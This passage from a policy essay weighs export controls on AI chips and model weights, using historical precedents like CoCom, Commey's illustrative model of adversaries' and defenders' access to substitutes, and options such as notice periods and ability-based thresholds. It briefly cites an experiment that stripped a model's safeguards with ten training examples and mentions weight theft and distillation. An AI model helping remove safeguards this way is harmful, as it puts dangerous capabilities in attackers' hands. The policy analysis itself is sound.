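### Failed controls and CoCom

Despite these differences, some critics see the chip controls as another failure in a long series. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to other countries keeps the United States ahead. Lewis gives the longest list of past failures. American restrictions on satellite parts led the European Union to subsidise its own suppliers, and a refusal to sell drones to Turkey led Turkey to build its own, which many observers consider better. Foreign companies advertised satellites and encryption as "ITAR-free", meaning free of American arms export rules.

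Lewis's most relevant example is the 1990s attempt to keep fast processors from China by limiting the speed of exports. Buyers got around the limit by combining slower chips, and processors improved so quickly that officials had to keep revising it. He adds that the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry.

Supporters of export controls have a precedent too. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an American-led group of Western countries, restricted the sale of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

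CoCom worked despite constant leaks. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that made Soviet submarines quieter. The Soviet Union also wasted much of what it obtained. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. That waste makes it hard to know how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom, since a badly run economy would have lagged anyway.

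The submarine affair can be used to argue for or against export controls. Galeev and Sastry treat it as a failure of allied enforcement, which implies that controls need better coordination. Lewis, evidently referring to the same case, says the United States responded by tightening its own controls on machine tools, which drove American toolmakers out of business.

Several of Lewis's examples, including Turkey and the European satellite makers, involve friendly countries rather than the rivals Washington wanted to slow. Their reaction mainly shows how controls can defeat the aim of keeping other countries reliant on American technology. Lewis goes too far in saying that the listed controls left opponents' capabilities unaffected, because the National Research Council found that the encryption rules had a real effect on the use of encryption abroad. His warning about processors is more convincing,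 because officials still have to revise the limits as chips improve, even though BIS's rules now make it harder to combine small chips.

CoCom is a poor guide to how well such a policy would work against China. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviet Union had no computer makers that could compete abroad, few foreign engineers, and little ability to retaliate. China exports technology, recruits specialists from companies such as TSMC, and controls supplies of rare earth minerals that chipmakers need. The Western allies also coordinated more closely then than they do now. Galeev and Sastry therefore advise modest expectations.

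*Superintelligence Strategy* instead compares AI with nuclear and chemical weapons, whose ingredients governments control through international supplier groups. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests. This correlation supports controlling chips to slow training, but it exaggerates how much a determined developer needs chips, because post-training and distillation can also improve a model.

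### Whom withholding delays

These historical arguments mostly consider the rival. Daniel Commey's model also considers the people who would use a withheld model for defence. Suppose a company keeps back a model that could help both attackers and defenders. Each group then looks for an adequate substitute, perhaps by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a foreign release. Commey assumes that a group's chance of success in the next week does not depend on how long it has already been looking. If it finds substitutes at an average rate of λ a year, its chance of having one after t years is:

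P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, and that defenders, who are scattered and often short of money, do so at 0.70. The adversaries then have about a 61 per cent chance of obtaining one within a year, with an average wait of 1.05 years. The defenders have about a 50 per cent chance and an average wait of 1.43 years. Commey chose the rates to illustrate the model and nobody has measured them, so these figures are not estimates of what would happen.

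Publishing the model would raise both groups' chances to 100 per cent. After a year, the gain would be 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, the group that is slower to find substitutes gains more from release. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, so release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'.

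Release may not be the better policy even when adversaries are faster. Amateur attackers have almost no way to obtain a substitute for a published model, so they gain nearly its full benefit. Nobody can recall the model if the results are bad. Its safeguards can deter some amateurs, although experts can remove those safeguards.

The model also helps show how another country's open-weight strategy affects a control. Rates from separate sources add up. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign releases add 1 a year to both groups' rates. The chance of a substitute within a year rises to 86 per cent for adversaries and 82 per cent for defenders. Withholding then delays adversaries much less and does less harm to defenders. Commey's equations treat the two groups' searches as independent, so they leave out the fact that a published model reaches both groups on the same day. After the release, each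 group's chips and skills determine how soon it can use the model.

Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions. At the illustrative settings, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of publication with safeguards, and permanent control is third. Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent of them and permanent control in 18 per cent, but permanent control's share rises to 32 per cent when the assumptions can vary more widely. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

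The exercise is useful in practice because it requires a government to name the people it expects to delay. The June order would have failed that test because it delayed American defenders as surely as foreign attackers.

### The policy choices

The case for keeping controls is strongest for chips and remote access, because publishing weights only partly undoes the effects of those controls. Their main weakness is enforcement. Galeev and Sastry recommend tracking chips after sale and covering data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which the November rule now does. They also stress allied cooperation, and cite a former head of BIS who compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river". The United States weakens its case for such cooperation by selling China H200s and taking a share of the proceeds.

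A licence for unreleased frontier weights would be a smaller measure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that rescinding the 2025 framework left its legal authority in place, so BIS could write a new rule. Companies already keep these weights secret for commercial reasons, so the main benefit would come from requiring them to guard against theft. The rule should lapse for a model once people can download one of similar ability, which officials should judge by testing the models. Hosted access needs separate treatment because the June order showed that a nationality rule fits it badly.

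A notice rule for publication would copy the encryption settlement of 2000. It would impose little burden and raise fewer First Amendment problems than a licence, provided officials could not use it to block a release. For AI, the notice would be more useful if it came some weeks before release. British and American government testers had 11 days to examine K3 before its weights came out. Suppose selected defenders received the model at the start of a 30-day notice period. Under Commey's assumed rates, a typical one would have roughly an 18 per cent chance of putting protection in place before both publication and the adversaries' first substitute. With 90 days' notice, the chance would be about 42 per cent. A notice that only told officials about a release would do little, because defenders need early access to benefit.

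Some writers want the release decision to depend on each model's risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject a simple choice between open and closed models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight and limit dangerous ones, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to approved researchers. This approach targets the danger better than a rule based on nationality and also covers domestic misuse. If the government imposed it, however, it would face the legal objections to licensing, because it would delay or prevent some releases. An American rule also would not affect Chinese developers' release decisions.

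Funding domestic open models serves a different aim, which is to keep other countries reliant on them. Many governments will build on a published model, whoever releases it. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 40 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China that disclose their methods, and 23 of them use an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send these users to Chinese models. This argument holds as long as the best open models are Chinese, because a Chinese laboratory would learn little from an American release of similar ability. But an American open model well ahead of the Chinese ones would save Chinese laboratories the computing that the chip controls are meant to deny them.

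American industry strongly favours this option over restrictions. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, since it profits from chips whichever model runs on them, but its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Germany's experience with GnuPG suggests that public money may do most good by making a free product easier to use, which costs far less than training a leading model.

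A model becomes public as soon as one developer releases it, so thresholds agreed between governments could work where a single country's rule cannot. Governments already use similar numbers. The abandoned American rule and the Chinese draft both refer to 10²⁶ training operations, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that European Union law presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. The same paper shows why computing alone is a poor measure, citing an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. DeepSeek's R1 would also have been below all three thresholds.

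An agreement based on tested abilities would therefore be more useful. The United States and China could, for example, agree to delay publication of any model that can attack well-defended networks without help until software companies had repaired the flaws it found. Each government would have to trust the other's tests or allow joint ones, and would reveal something about its own cyber weapons in the process. Countries that depend on free models would have reason to object, since the two largest suppliers would jointly decide when everyone else could have the next one.
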